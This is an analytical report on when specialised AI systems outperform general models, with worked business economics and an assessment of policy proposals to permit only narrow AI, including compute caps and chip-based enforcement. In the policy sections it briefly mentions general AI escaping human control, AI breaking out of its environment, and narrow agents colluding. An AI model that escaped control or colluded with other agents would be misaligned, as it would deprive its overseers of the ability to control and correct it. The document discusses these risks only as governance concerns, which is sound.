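The formula assumes that more general training improves performance in the field. This assumption fails when the general training data contains little of what the field requires. Training on more web pages will make a model better at law, since many of them discuss law, but it will help little with predicting protein structures, since very few pages give the position of every atom in a protein.

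*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose two states of the world would lead to the same text in every training context. A model that treats them as the same predicts the text just as well as one that distinguishes them, so training doesn't reward learning the difference. The simplest model that predicts perfectly will leave it out.

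If nothing in the training text depends on whether part of a protein bends left or right, a model can predict the text equally well without learning the difference. In Dalla Riva's framework, examples in the prompt can't teach a trained model distinctions it never learned, but further training can. His experiments used very small models trained on translations of a few books, so they illustrate the theory but don't show which distinctions a frontier model lacks.

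Errors on SEE fit the same pattern. The most common cause, behind a third of a typical model's errors, was imprecise reading of images, such as getting a value on a graph wrong. General models see plenty of graphs in training, but the accompanying text rarely depends on the exact height of a curve. Tools can prevent some of these errors. All ten models that could search the web and run code to measure the images did better with those tools. Qwen3.8 Flash improved the most, from 36.6% to 45.5%.

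When general training adds almost nothing in a field, *g* is close to 1 and the formula gives a very long lead. But that lead can end suddenly if someone adds the missing data. A small amount of added image-analysis data was enough for Vision Banana to beat SAM 3 on some tests.

Private data protects a specialised system's lead only if it contains something that public data doesn't. Bloomberg had decades of financial documents that nobody else could use in the same form, but much of what a model could learn from them about financial language was also available on the web. A hospital's records of how its own patients responded to treatment would be harder to replace.

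#### Tests near their ceiling

A lead can seem to disappear when a test becomes too easy, even if the specialist is still better. Suppose a specialist makes half as many errors as the best general model. On a 500-question test, scores of 90% and 80% would show this clearly. If both systems improve to 98% and 96%, the specialist still makes half as many errors, but the gap is only two points. That is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

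Ha and colleagues think the standard medical tests are close to this point. The crossover dates for Med-PaLM 2 and Med-Gemini on MedQA are therefore weaker evidence about medical ability than the date for Med-PaLM, whose score was much lower. Faulty questions make the problem worse because they prevent even a perfect system from scoring 100%.

#### Fields that laboratories choose

General models improve faster in some fields than in others because their developers put more work into some fields. Mathematics and programming attract a lot of effort, partly because software can grade millions of attempts cheaply. Customers also pay well for programming tools. Developers have less reason to make a chatbot good at chess, since free chess engines already beat every human.

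In a neglected field, effective compute might grow by a factor of 3 a year instead of 15. The same specialist, with *M* at 10 and a frontier base, would then lead for 2.1 years instead of 10 months. The factor of 3 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured growth in effective compute field by field.

A laboratory can also decide to add the field's tasks to its general model's training, which gives the model part of the benefit of specialisation. If that is worth a factor of 5, half of what the specialist gained, the specialist's remaining lead shrinks by about seven months as soon as the new model comes out. Claude's sudden jump on the robot-control test RoboDojo looks more like a change of this kind than like steady general progress, though Anthropic may have made other improvements too.

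For a specialist company, the laboratories' plans may therefore matter more than their average rate of progress. They are likely to target fields with easily graded tasks and many paying customers. Most of the fields in which general models have already caught up fit that description.

### Are general models just many specialists combined?

If laboratories catch up by training their models on one field after another, crediting generality for the result may be misleading. In a 2025 letter in his newsletter, *The Batch*, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng made the related argument that developers improve language models in a more piecemeal way than most people realise. When a model is weak in some area, they gather or create data or build practice tasks for that area, and train the model on them. On this view, a general model combines many specialised abilities, and GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM because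 its training also covered medicine.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that specialised systems should win in the end. Co-author Yann LeCun is a prominent critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. They reason that because resources are limited, a system trained only on a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads the same amount of training over many. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

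The dispute is partly about what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues claim that even humans are specialists, and that we seem general to ourselves because we can't perceive what we can't do. They cite Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, who is weak compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the brain is general in a different sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of any of these.

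The argument from limited resources doesn't determine which kind of system will do better on a particular job, because it compares systems with equal budgets, and specialised and general models rarely have equal budgets. A general model has customers in many fields, so its developer can afford far more training. Finance presumably made up a much larger share of BloombergGPT's training than of GPT-4's, but GPT-4 used 85 times as much computation, so it could still have had more training on finance in total.

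The "No Free Lunch" theorem covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern, but real jobs have a lot in common. Lawyers, doctors and accountants all read long documents, do arithmetic and explain their conclusions. If training in one field improves performance in another, a general model doesn't have to divide its effort between them as it would if they were unrelated.

#### Does training transfer between fields?

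Seto and colleagues show that this overlap matters with a deliberately simple experiment. They trained a tiny model on two lists of invented names and phone numbers. They either trained it on both lists throughout or split it partway into two copies, each of which continued with one list. When the lists had nothing in common and training was short, splitting early gave much better recall, because a single model couldn't memorise everything. When the lists were identical, shared training was always better. Real fields fall somewhere between these two cases.

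Code Llama is evidence of transfer at a more realistic scale. Malaquias Junior and colleagues report that training on code worked better starting from the general Llama 2 than from an untrained network of the same design. General text had therefore taught the model something useful for programming. They also cite earlier work in which starting from a general model helped most when code was scarce and could hurt when it was plentiful.

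Transfer from a specialised field to other fields is much weaker. Harmon and colleagues found that continued pretraining on code or mathematics rarely improved performance in other fields. This supports Ng, since a laboratory apparently can't improve its model's performance in medicine by training it on more code.

Training on worked reasoning gave better results. Models that started from a plain base model improved substantially in mathematics and logic, and usually lost little of their earlier ability except on questions about culture and general knowledge. The gains in mathematics are poor evidence of transfer, because developers train such models heavily on mathematical problems. The gains in logic are somewhat better evidence, although logic puzzles are more like mathematics than like law or medicine.

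Harvey's results suggest that working habits, such as finishing the document and copying figures accurately, transfer best between fields. A laboratory that uses programming tasks to teach its model these habits may also improve the model's legal work, even without training it specifically for law.

Ng therefore seems right about knowledge but not about every skill. Developers have to add facts and specialised data to the training one field at a time, while reasoning and careful work carry over between fields at least in part. No study cited here measures how much of a general model's progress in one field comes from training in others, and laboratories publish too little about their data for outsiders to work it out.

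Knowing the cause of a crossover helps to predict which leads will last, though the cause makes no difference to a customer who only wants the best tool. A lead based on data that general models lack should last until a laboratory obtains similar data and has a reason to use it.

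## When is it worth building a specialised system?

A company or public body that wants AI for a particular field has three main options. It can build a specialised system now, wait for general models to become good enough, or adapt each new general model through light retraining or a better harness. Building now can give the largest lead, but it costs the most, and general models may catch up before the system has paid for itself. Waiting costs almost nothing but leaves users with a worse tool in the meantime. Each adaptation costs less than building a specialised system, but the work has to be repeated for every new model.

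### A worked example

Suppose a specialised system costs $10 million and takes six months to build. It earns $1.5 million a month while it is ahead of general models and nothing afterwards. If general models catch up in month *T*, counted from the start of the project, the profit in millions of dollars is:

profit = 1.5 × (*T* − 6) − 10

| General models catch up | Months ahead | Revenue | Profit | Profit if 40% of the cost is reusable |
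|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0 | $0 | −$10 million | −$6 million |
| Month 10 | 4 | $6 million | −$4 million | $0 |
| Month 12.7 | 6.7 | $10 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Month 14 | 8 | $12 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Month 20 | 14 | $21 million | $11 million | $15 million |

The project breaks even if the lead lasts 6.7 months after release. The estimated median lead of 8 months would be enough, but that estimate includes fields such as weather and protein structure, where leads last for years. The lead lasted at least 6.7 months in only six of the 17 dated cases in text-based fields, mathematics, programming and puzzles.

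Delays are expensive because they shorten the time the specialised system is ahead of general models. If building takes nine months instead of six and general models still catch up in month 14, the $2 million profit becomes a loss of $2.5 million.

The last column assumes that $4 million of the cost went on things the company can use again in its next system. The budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost | Useful for the next system? |
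|---|---|---|
| Licensing and cleaning private data | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Test set and graders | $1 million | Yes |
| Connections to customers' software | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Computing time for training | $4 million | No |
| Engineers' work on this base model | $2 million | No |

Once the reusable items exist, adapting new models is much cheaper. Suppose each round of retraining costs $1 million. A round pays for itself if the retrained model stays ahead for 20 days. If the model stays ahead for three months, the round makes $3.5 million in profit, and two such rounds cover the original $4 million with $3 million left over. But a retrained model that never gets ahead earns nothing in this example, however little the retraining costs.

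It makes sense to build the test set first. If the next general model already passes the test, the company has lost $1 million instead of $10 million. If several models in a row barely improve, the company has some evidence that a specialised system's lead would last.

The example overstates revenue in the first few months, because customers take time to sign up. It understates revenue after a general model catches up, because customers don't all leave that day.

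### The 1999 argument for waiting

The idea that it can pay to wait for better technology is older than language models. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, applied it to long computer calculations. Under Moore's law, as they used it, the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take *N* months on a computer bought today. If the researchers wait *s* months and then buy a faster one, they finish after:

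total months = *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

If a calculation would take 41.2 months on a current computer, the best plan is to wait a year and run it on a newer one. The newer computer needs only 26 months, so the result arrives about three months sooner than if the researchers started at once. If the calculation would take less than 26 months on the current computer, waiting delays the result.

Gottbrath and colleagues wrote the paper in two days, partly as a joke, but others took the rule seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 work on the vibrations of stars, cites it when discussing a parallel computer built specially for the research. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since that computer was finished, and a smaller, cheaper machine with 16 processors could match it.

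Researchers have also applied the rule to AI. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) estimated that developers should not train a model for more than 14 or 15 months, because a run that started later would use better hardware and algorithms and overtake it. A later analysis by Epoch AI put the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If building a specialised system consisted entirely of computation and effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, the limit would be even shorter, at about 4.4 months instead of 26. The company in the example should then wait about six weeks before starting its six-month project.

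But much of the work doesn't involve computation, so a company can do it while waiting for a better base model. Negotiating access to hospital records, for example, will probably take as long next year as it does now. Gottbrath and colleagues suggested spending the wait at the beach, because their imaginary researchers had no other work to do. Developers can also benefit from progress after they start. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through a training run, and a company can switch to a newer base model before the expensive training begins.

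Waiting also carries different risks in AI. An astronomer who waits for faster computers gets the same result, possibly sooner. But a specialised AI system earns most of its money before general models catch up, so a company that waits to build one could lose customers to a rival or find that a general model already does the job.

Finally, the formula works only if the rate of progress is predictable. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting argument, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Progress in AI is harder to predict, especially in a single field, where one new model can bring a sudden jump.

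The 1999 rule is still a useful guide to how long a project should take. A company that can adapt an existing model in a few weeks has little reason to wait for better general models, but one that plans to spend a year training a model from scratch risks being overtaken by them before it finishes.

### What a company keeps when it loses its lead

A company's private data remains useful after general models catch up with its specialised system, because the company can train its next model on that data. Variant's *When Domain-Specific Models Win* argues that such data is the main protection for specialised models. Variant manages investment funds, so it could profit if companies that build these models succeed.

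In Variant's view, a lead is safest when competitors have no easy way to check whether a model's answers are right. Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, which is free, so any AI lab can generate checked proofs and train on them. Drug developers need laboratory experiments to check a model's answers, and these are slow and expensive. They can also keep most of their early results private, including which compounds they abandoned and why.

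Variant's example is Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of the AlphaFold team and has partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly. Variant expects these partnerships to give Isomorphic private experimental data. This is plausible because Isomorphic would receive a share of sales and both sides would gain from better predictions. But Variant acknowledges that the published terms don't mention sharing data.

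The mathematical example supports Variant's point about leads that are easy to copy. Harmonic's Lean prover Aristotle scored 71% on ProofBench, 15 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but it only matched GPT-5.4 on MathArena's 41 research theorems.

Test sets and graded tasks also stay useful when a company changes its base model. The company can run its tests on each new general model within days of release and decide whether to switch. Graded tasks are more valuable because the company can also train on them. They lose much of their value if the labs that develop general models buy or build similar tasks, which is easier in law or accounting than in drug discovery.

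Integration into customers' work can last longer than any of these. Chen and Burch (2026), in *The Case for Specialized AI*, argue that customers find it hard to leave a system that handles their work from start to finish and connects to their data. They wrote for Contrary, a venture firm whose clients may invest in such companies. They cite, among other evidence, a comparison of 25 possible reasons for success with AI, in which redesigning the work correlated most strongly with profits. The correlation may partly reflect good management, since well-run companies are more likely both to redesign their work and to make money.

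Chen and Burch also compare general models to cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 63% of that market, but companies such as Snowflake and Databricks built large businesses on cloud platforms. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a better general model may replace a legal assistant built on it, whereas faster servers don't replace Snowflake's software.

Some of the evidence that specialised models are more accurate is weak because it is outdated. Examples include Med-PaLM 2's exam score from 2023 and lawyers' preference for Harvey's 2024 model over GPT-4.

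A specialised model's weights are the least durable part of the investment. If a company retrains a 30-billion-parameter model and then switches to a larger one with a different design, it has to train again because it can't copy the changes across. The old model can still label data or write practice examples for its replacement, but customers won't pay much for it once other models are both more accurate and cheaper.

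### Keeping a specialist that is no longer the most accurate

A specialised system can stay in use because it is cheaper, faster or easier to control. Variant reports that Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, scored slightly below GPT-5.4 on two coding tests but cost one-fifth as much for input. Cursor made it by retraining the open-weight Kimi K2.5, partly on records of which suggestions programmers had accepted, rejected or edited.

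In the worked example, the company lost $4 million if general models caught up in month 10. Suppose some customers stay because the specialised system is cheaper, answers faster or runs on their own machines, and they bring in $0.5 million a month after running costs. The company breaks even in month 18. If general models become cheaper before then, the specialised system may lose its price advantage, and only customers who need faster answers or need to run the system on their own machines will have a reason to stay.

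Variant considers low cost a less attractive basis for a business than high quality. It notes that Claude Code has won many users despite its higher price. Paying more makes sense for programmers, whose time is expensive compared with the model's fees. A company that sorts millions of routine documents has more reason to choose the cheaper system.

### Advice to build on general models

According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*, OpenAI's chief executive told the technology podcast 20VC in April 2024 that start-ups could assume either that models would stay as they were or that they would keep improving quickly. Altman thought 95% of start-ups should assume the second, but that many had assumed the first. He warned that if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, companies that had built only for GPT-4's limits would be "steamrolled".

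OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, suggested asking how a company would react to a model 100 times better than the current one. A company that would want to use it immediately is probably on the right track, while one that would fear it has probably built something the model could replace.

Both men had a commercial interest in this advice, since OpenAI sells models to start-ups and competes with some of them. The head of one AI start-up, who also had an interest, replied in Fortune (2024) that the warning was no cause for worry. Harvey's experience partly supports each side, because general models outperformed its 2024 systems within a year, but the company kept going by changing its strategy.

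Academic researchers have different interests from companies that sell models. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, the political scientist Shreyas Meher advises most colleagues to start by lightly retraining a recent general model. He doesn't sell a model, but he did build Confli-mBERT, the retrained model in his comparison, and released it for free.

Meher trained Confli-mBERT on about 170,000 descriptions of terrorist attacks from before 2017 and tested it on later ones. It classified 75.5% correctly, compared with 79.3% for the specialist ConfliBERT. The two models performed almost equally well on bombings and kidnappings, and differed most on hijackings, sieges with hostages and unarmed assaults.

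These three kinds of attack make up only 1.7% of the test data, so failing to spot them can't explain the whole four-point gap. Confli-mBERT may also have applied the rare labels to ordinary attacks, because Meher's training gave rare events much more weight. His advice is still reasonable. A researcher who counts bombings can use the cheaper Confli-mBERT, while one who studies hijackings may need the specialist model and should check its results by hand.

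According to TechTarget, the researchers who studied clinical tools in *Nature Medicine* suggest that hospitals both develop models using their own data and use general models for less sensitive tasks. Some of them work at a hospital that already runs a private version of GPT, so their advice resembles what their employer does.

### What OpenEvidence's valuation shows

Investors can value a specialised company highly even when its product does worse than general models in tests. CNA's *Medical AI startup OpenEvidence doubles valuation to $12 billion in latest round* reports that OpenEvidence raised $250 million in January 2026, at twice its valuation three months earlier. The first version of the study in which general models did better had appeared in December 2025.

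OpenEvidence's valuation kept rising after *Nature Medicine* published the study in June. In September, Mint's *What is OpenEvidence, the ‘ChatGPT for doctors’* put it at $15 billion, based on unnamed sources who had spoken to Business Insider.

Besides its test scores, OpenEvidence could offer investors a large user base and agreements with publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It reported 18 million consultations in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier, and said that more than 40% of US physicians used it daily. Clinicians in the United States and Canada use it for free, so they can adopt it without waiting for hospitals to buy it.

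These advantages may also appeal to developers of general models. Mint reports that Anthropic is working with OpenEvidence to offer a free version to healthcare providers in about 100 countries. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, so it isn't clear how much Anthropic values OpenEvidence's users and content.

Investors still cared about accuracy, or at least their impression of it. GV, which has a seat on the company's board, explains in *OpenEvidence* why it led an earlier funding round. It emphasises how fast doctors had adopted the product, but also says colleagues with medical training found its answers better than those of other platforms. The company doesn't seem to think popularity is enough either. The company's founder said most of the money raised in January would be spent on computing and training new models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence clinches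 $250M series D as AI platform sees explosive growth*.

OpenEvidence's valuation shows that a specialised company can attract money without a clear lead on tests. But a valuation only reflects what investors expect, and the company may never earn enough to justify it.

### Public and charitable funders

A charity or government usually wants people to have a useful system sooner, so its project can succeed even if the system never earns anything. Suppose a charity spends $10 million on a tool for detecting dangerous viruses, and the tool is ready in month 6. If companies would otherwise have supplied an equally good one in month 14, people can use the tool eight months earlier, at a cost of $1.25 million per month. If companies would have supplied it in month 7, the charity has spent $10 million to make it available one month earlier.

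In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) say they want more people to work on AI tools that reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They expect companies to supply most valuable tools soon after general AI makes them possible. Funding a commercially attractive tool might therefore make it available only weeks or months sooner, compared with many months or even years for a tool with few paying customers.

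Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a short gain can be worth paying for. A tool that protects against a danger is far more useful if it arrives before the danger does. They accept that the next generation of models may make an improved harness obsolete, but think building it can still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period or produces data for later systems. They also say it is sometimes better to wait and have the work done cheaply later. Because their examples are mostly about future tools, we can't tell from them how often funders achieve gains of this size.

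Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, cancelled a planned £18 million award shortly before applications closed. The money would have gone to a non-profit to develop AI that could help prove mathematically that other systems are safe. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme's director, David Dalrymple, had come to expect general models to gain many of the necessary abilities "by default", and thought the agency would probably have rejected every team anyway.

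ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* confirms that the agency moved the money to other parts of the programme. The agency now puts more effort into software tools for writing and checking proofs, which general models can use as they improve. One proposed project is a firewall with a mathematical proof that it does what its designers intended. ARIA plans to release the tools openly, so AI laboratories can train their models on them.

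The VeriContest results of October 2026 support Dalrymple's forecast, at least for proofs about software. If ARIA had spent the money on a specialised prover, general models might well have caught up with it soon after it was ready.

ARIA's approach may also speed up general AI. A company would normally keep its best training tasks from the large laboratories, but ARIA wants those laboratories to use its tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer tests that improve the intended skill without improving many others, since faster general progress could bring new dangers sooner. ARIA's tools may not be that narrow, because training on proofs could improve reasoning well beyond software safety.

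## Could a country or alliance that allows only narrow AI keep up with rivals?

A country that allowed only narrow AI would probably fall behind within a year or two in work that mainly involves text, if its rivals kept improving general models. It could keep up for much longer in fields such as weather forecasting, where specialised systems are still well ahead. If an agreement also bound its rivals, the main difficulty would be making sure nobody cheated.

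People who propose allowing only narrow AI accept some loss of capability because they think the most capable general systems could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. How much capability is lost depends on what the rules allow, and the main proposals allow more than the phrase "narrow AI" suggests.

### What the proposals would allow

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He defines narrow AI as a system, such as a chess program or AlphaFold, that developers train for one task or a family of tasks and have to retrain for anything else.

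He would stop anyone from building systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of top human experts. He would allow what he calls Tool AI, which includes both narrow systems and general models at roughly human level, provided people can reliably control them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would face today's rules and no new liability.

Two limits on computation would support this. No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total, or run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. The first limit is about 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, and no model had reached it when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025. If training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since GPT-4 came out, the largest training runs reached the limit between mid-2025 and early 2026. Enforcing it now might therefore mean withdrawing models already in use.

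*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions to control AI. starship006 (2024), a critic of the plan, lists its four conditions: no AI may improve other AIs, be able to break out of its environment, have abilities that nobody can bound, or reach a superhuman level at general tasks. The critic considers these conditions burdensome and expects the measures needed to meet them to be unpopular. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan, because all frontier development would have to go through one international body.

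The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published a draft international agreement with a similar purpose in November 2025. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and halt research that leads towards superintelligence. People could still use existing AI.

In Eric Drexler's model of "Comprehensive AI Services", which Aguirre cites, many separate services, each with a limited job, could together do about as much as one general system. Aguirre hopes that people could monitor how such services work together, which they can't do with the parts of one large network.

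*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a general system but removing its goals. The planned "Scientist AI" would explain evidence and estimate probabilities without trying to change the world. Where a field needs a generalist's creativity, the Scientist AI could produce artificial data for training narrow systems. Developers could also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The resulting systems would keep some of the generalist's ability to handle new problems but would know only the relevant science.

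Relins and Birks (2026), writing about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, prefer narrow tools because people can test them. A system that compares two faces has an error rate, and testers can check whether the rate is higher for one ethnic group. A summary of a witness statement has no such rate, and it can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true. They recommend that police use a narrow tool wherever one would work, and pause operational use of general models until researchers know how to test them for police work. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

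None of these proposals bans every general model everywhere. A narrow-only regime in the strict sense would go further than any of them.

### Which systems would a strict ban remove?

Relins and Birks argue that the line between narrow and general AI "must follow the model, not the wrapper". Under this rule, a tool built on a general model counts as general even if its job is very limited. If a general model performs even one step in a longer process, the whole process counts as general.

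The rule is sensible for safety testing, because a model's faults carry over into every product built on it. But a ban based on the rule would remove most of the best recent specialists in text-based fields, such as Harvey's Tenet, which is a retrained Kimi K3, and MedGemma, which is a retrained Gemma. Of the 18 specialists that general models are known to have matched, at least 12 were made from general models or built around them. The five specialists that still lead general models are other kinds of system, such as AlphaFold and chess engines.

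A strict ban would therefore keep the specialised systems with the longest leads and remove most of those with short ones. The country would lose the removed systems' abilities as well as their leads. It would still have NLLB for translation and small classifiers for sorting headlines, but nothing that could draft a contract or answer an unexpected medical question.

Developers could try to train specialised language models from scratch, as Bloomberg did for finance with BloombergGPT. But nearly half of BloombergGPT's training text came from outside finance, so a strict regulator might count it as general too. Without that text, it would probably have been worse at finance, judging by Code Llama, which learned programming better by starting from a general model than from an untrained network.

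A looser ban could apply to how a model is used instead of to the model itself, so a company could retrain a general model and sell it for one field. Tenet would then be legal as a narrow system, even though it kept most of K3's other skills and a user could give it work from another field. A regulator who wants systems that can do only one job would benefit if retraining made a model forget its other skills.

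The method in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI paper comes closest to solving this problem, because a small model trained only on one field's data never learns about other fields. AlphaProof is a partial precedent, since it practised on problems that Gemini had translated but can only write proofs in Lean. The Scientist AI method still requires a general model to produce the data, so a country using it would have narrow AI in its hospitals and offices and a general model under guard elsewhere. If that model stopped improving, the narrow systems' data would presumably stop improving too.

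Narrowness also doesn't guarantee safety. Aguirre would apply stricter rules to an expert virology system even if it were narrow and only answered questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow agents could collude.

### Why past leads are a poor guide

The median lead of about 8 months arose while general models kept improving and anyone could build a specialist on one. Rules that allow only narrow AI would change both conditions, with opposite effects. Specialists would keep any lead they had if no general model could improve, but many would never gain one if developers couldn't start from a general model.

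The number of months is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for a country that allows only narrow AI. The underlying rates of progress are more useful, and they depend on who has to follow that restriction.

### If a ban binds everyone

If every country stopped developing general models, a country would only have to match its rivals' narrow systems to keep up. A country with plenty of data and engineers could do that. It would be harder to detect a country that secretly kept developing general models.

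Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because a handful of companies control the supply of AI chips. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips. Controls built into the chips could also let a government or treaty body limit which chips may connect to each other, or require a fresh licence after a set amount of computation.

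Timed messages could even show roughly where a chip is. A station sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several stations could narrow down the position.

Better algorithms would weaken a cap on computation. The estimate used earlier is that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ within five years to keep the same limit on capability. That is a fifth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. Inspectors would then have to monitor many more computers, including much smaller ones. Aguirre acknowledges the problem and expects caps to give countries time to develop better rules.

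A ban on general models also wouldn't remove the ones people have already downloaded. Governments could stop companies from offering Kimi K3, but they couldn't recall every copy. A country that cheated could build on one of those copies instead of training a model from scratch.

### If only one side bans general models

In an appendix to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre suggests that the United States start by pausing training runs above the cap and tell other countries that it may lift the pause if they refuse to follow. He does not recommend that it stop alone for good. He also points out that a ban in one place is easy to get around by moving elsewhere.

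The earlier formula for how long a lead lasts can be extended to a country that permanently allows only narrow AI. In that formula the specialist never improved, but a country's narrow systems would presumably improve every year. Let *n* be the factor by which the narrow systems' effective compute grows in a year, and *g* the same factor for rivals' general models. As before, *M* is what specialisation is worth. Both sides start from equally good base models.

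After *L* years, a narrow system performs like a general model with *M* × *n*ᴸ times the starting effective compute. Rivals' general models have reached *g*ᴸ. The lead ends when the two are equal, which gives:

*L* = ln(*M*) / (ln(*g*) − ln(*n*))

A value of 3 for *n* assumes that narrow systems gain from better algorithms while the computation spent on them stays the same. The table shows the lead in years when *M* is 10.

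| Rivals' yearly growth (*g*) | *n* = 1 | *n* = 3 | *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.5 | No end |
| 3 | 2.1 | No end | No end |

With the central values of *g* = 15 and *n* = 3, the lead lasts about 17 months. It would last 10 months if *M* were 4 instead of 10, and 29 months if *M* were 50. These figures are rough arithmetic, and nobody has tested them as a forecast.

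The rivals' growth rate matters more than anything the narrow-only side does to improve *M*. At fivefold growth the lead triples to 4.5 years, and if both sides improve equally fast, the lead never ends. A one-off improvement extends the lead by only a fixed amount. Redirecting the country's chips from general models to narrow ones and making each narrow system ten times better in effective compute would add another 17 months.

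Once narrow systems lose their lead, they fall behind quickly. With the central values, rivals' general models would perform as if they had about 300 times as much effective compute as the narrow systems five years after the ban, even in the narrow systems' own fields. By the same measure, BloombergGPT trailed GPT-4 by a factor of only 8.5.

#### Who is in the alliance

An alliance that controlled the chip supply could slow its rivals. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands belonged, they could refuse to sell rivals the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. If this stopped rivals from adding any computation, better algorithms alone would give them a *g* of about 3, and the narrow side would keep its lead indefinitely.

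Real export controls would probably do much less than that, since rivals already own many chips and can make some of their own. If controls cut the yearly growth in computation from 5-fold to 2-fold, *g* would be 6 and the lead would last 3.3 years. A country outside the chip supply chain, acting alone, could not slow rivals this way and should expect a lead closer to the 17 months.

#### Rivals can specialise too

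The formula compares the narrow side's specialists with the rivals' ordinary general models. But the rivals could also retrain their newest models for law or medicine, as Harvey does. Those specialists would start level with the narrow side's and immediately pull ahead, by a factor of *g*/*n* a year (5 with the central values).

The 17 months is therefore how long a rival's ordinary general model would take to match the narrow side's specialists. The narrow side would probably stop having the best system in each text-based field much sooner. Under a strict ban it would start at a disadvantage, because its text specialists couldn't be built on a general model. If their base models were as far behind as BloombergGPT's was, rivals would be ahead from the first day.

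### What the formula leaves out

#### Breadth

The formula covers one field at a time, while an economy contains thousands of kinds of work. A specialised system that costs $10 million, as in the earlier example, is cheap for a government, and a thousand of them would cost $10 billion. The bigger obstacles are data and people. Relins and Birks point out that every narrow tool needs good labelled examples, a tested method and expert engineers, while a new use for a general model requires only a prompt. They favour narrow tools but expect that in many cases no suitable one will be available.

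Work that crosses fields is harder still. If a job passes through ten narrow tools and each handover succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time unless somebody checks it. A general model also makes mistakes over ten steps, but it can detect that the last step contradicts the first. In a country that allows only narrow AI, people would have to check for such contradictions.

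#### Adoption

A better model gives a country little advantage until people use it. If rivals took two years to bring new general models into their hospitals and factories, and the narrow-only country installed its tools in six months, its lead in use would last 18 months longer than its lead in tests.

Relins and Birks describe narrow tools as slow and expensive to build, and report that staff often start using general models before their employers have decided anything. But they argue that properly checking a general model's analysis means redoing it, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save. General models may therefore add less than their test scores suggest in public services where somebody has to check everything.

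#### Secrecy

Outsiders see only the models that developers release or describe. The version of GPT-4 that matched Med-PaLM 2, for example, was unreleased. A rival government could hide a much larger advance, particularly in cyber security, where developers already restrict their best models to approved customers. A country that allowed only narrow AI and judged its position from public tests would probably learn too late that it had fallen behind.

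#### Fields where specialists stay ahead

In protein structure, weather and prediction from tabular data, general models have hardly begun to catch up, so *g* is close to 1 and narrow systems could stay ahead indefinitely. A country that allows only narrow AI could design drugs with its own version of AlphaFold and forecast storms as well as anyone.

A country that allows only narrow AI would have no advantage over its rivals in these fields, though, because they could use the same specialised systems. Its rivals could also have a general model run those systems, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with SAM 3. The narrow-only country would have to use people for that.

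### If general models stay at today's level

A country that froze general models at their current level would lose much less than one that banned them, because people could keep using them for everything they already do. Companies could also build specialised systems on them, so Tenet and its successors would be legal. MIRI's draft and Aguirre's caps are closer to such a freeze than to a rule that allows only narrow AI.

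If the freeze bound everyone, specialised systems would become much better investments. The $10 million system in the earlier example, which made a profit of $2 million from an 8-month lead, would make a profit of $80 million if it stayed ahead for five years. More companies would build specialised systems, and they would spend more on each one. Nobody knows how far they could get by repeatedly retraining the same base model. A second round of Harvey's legal training would probably improve K3 less than the first did.

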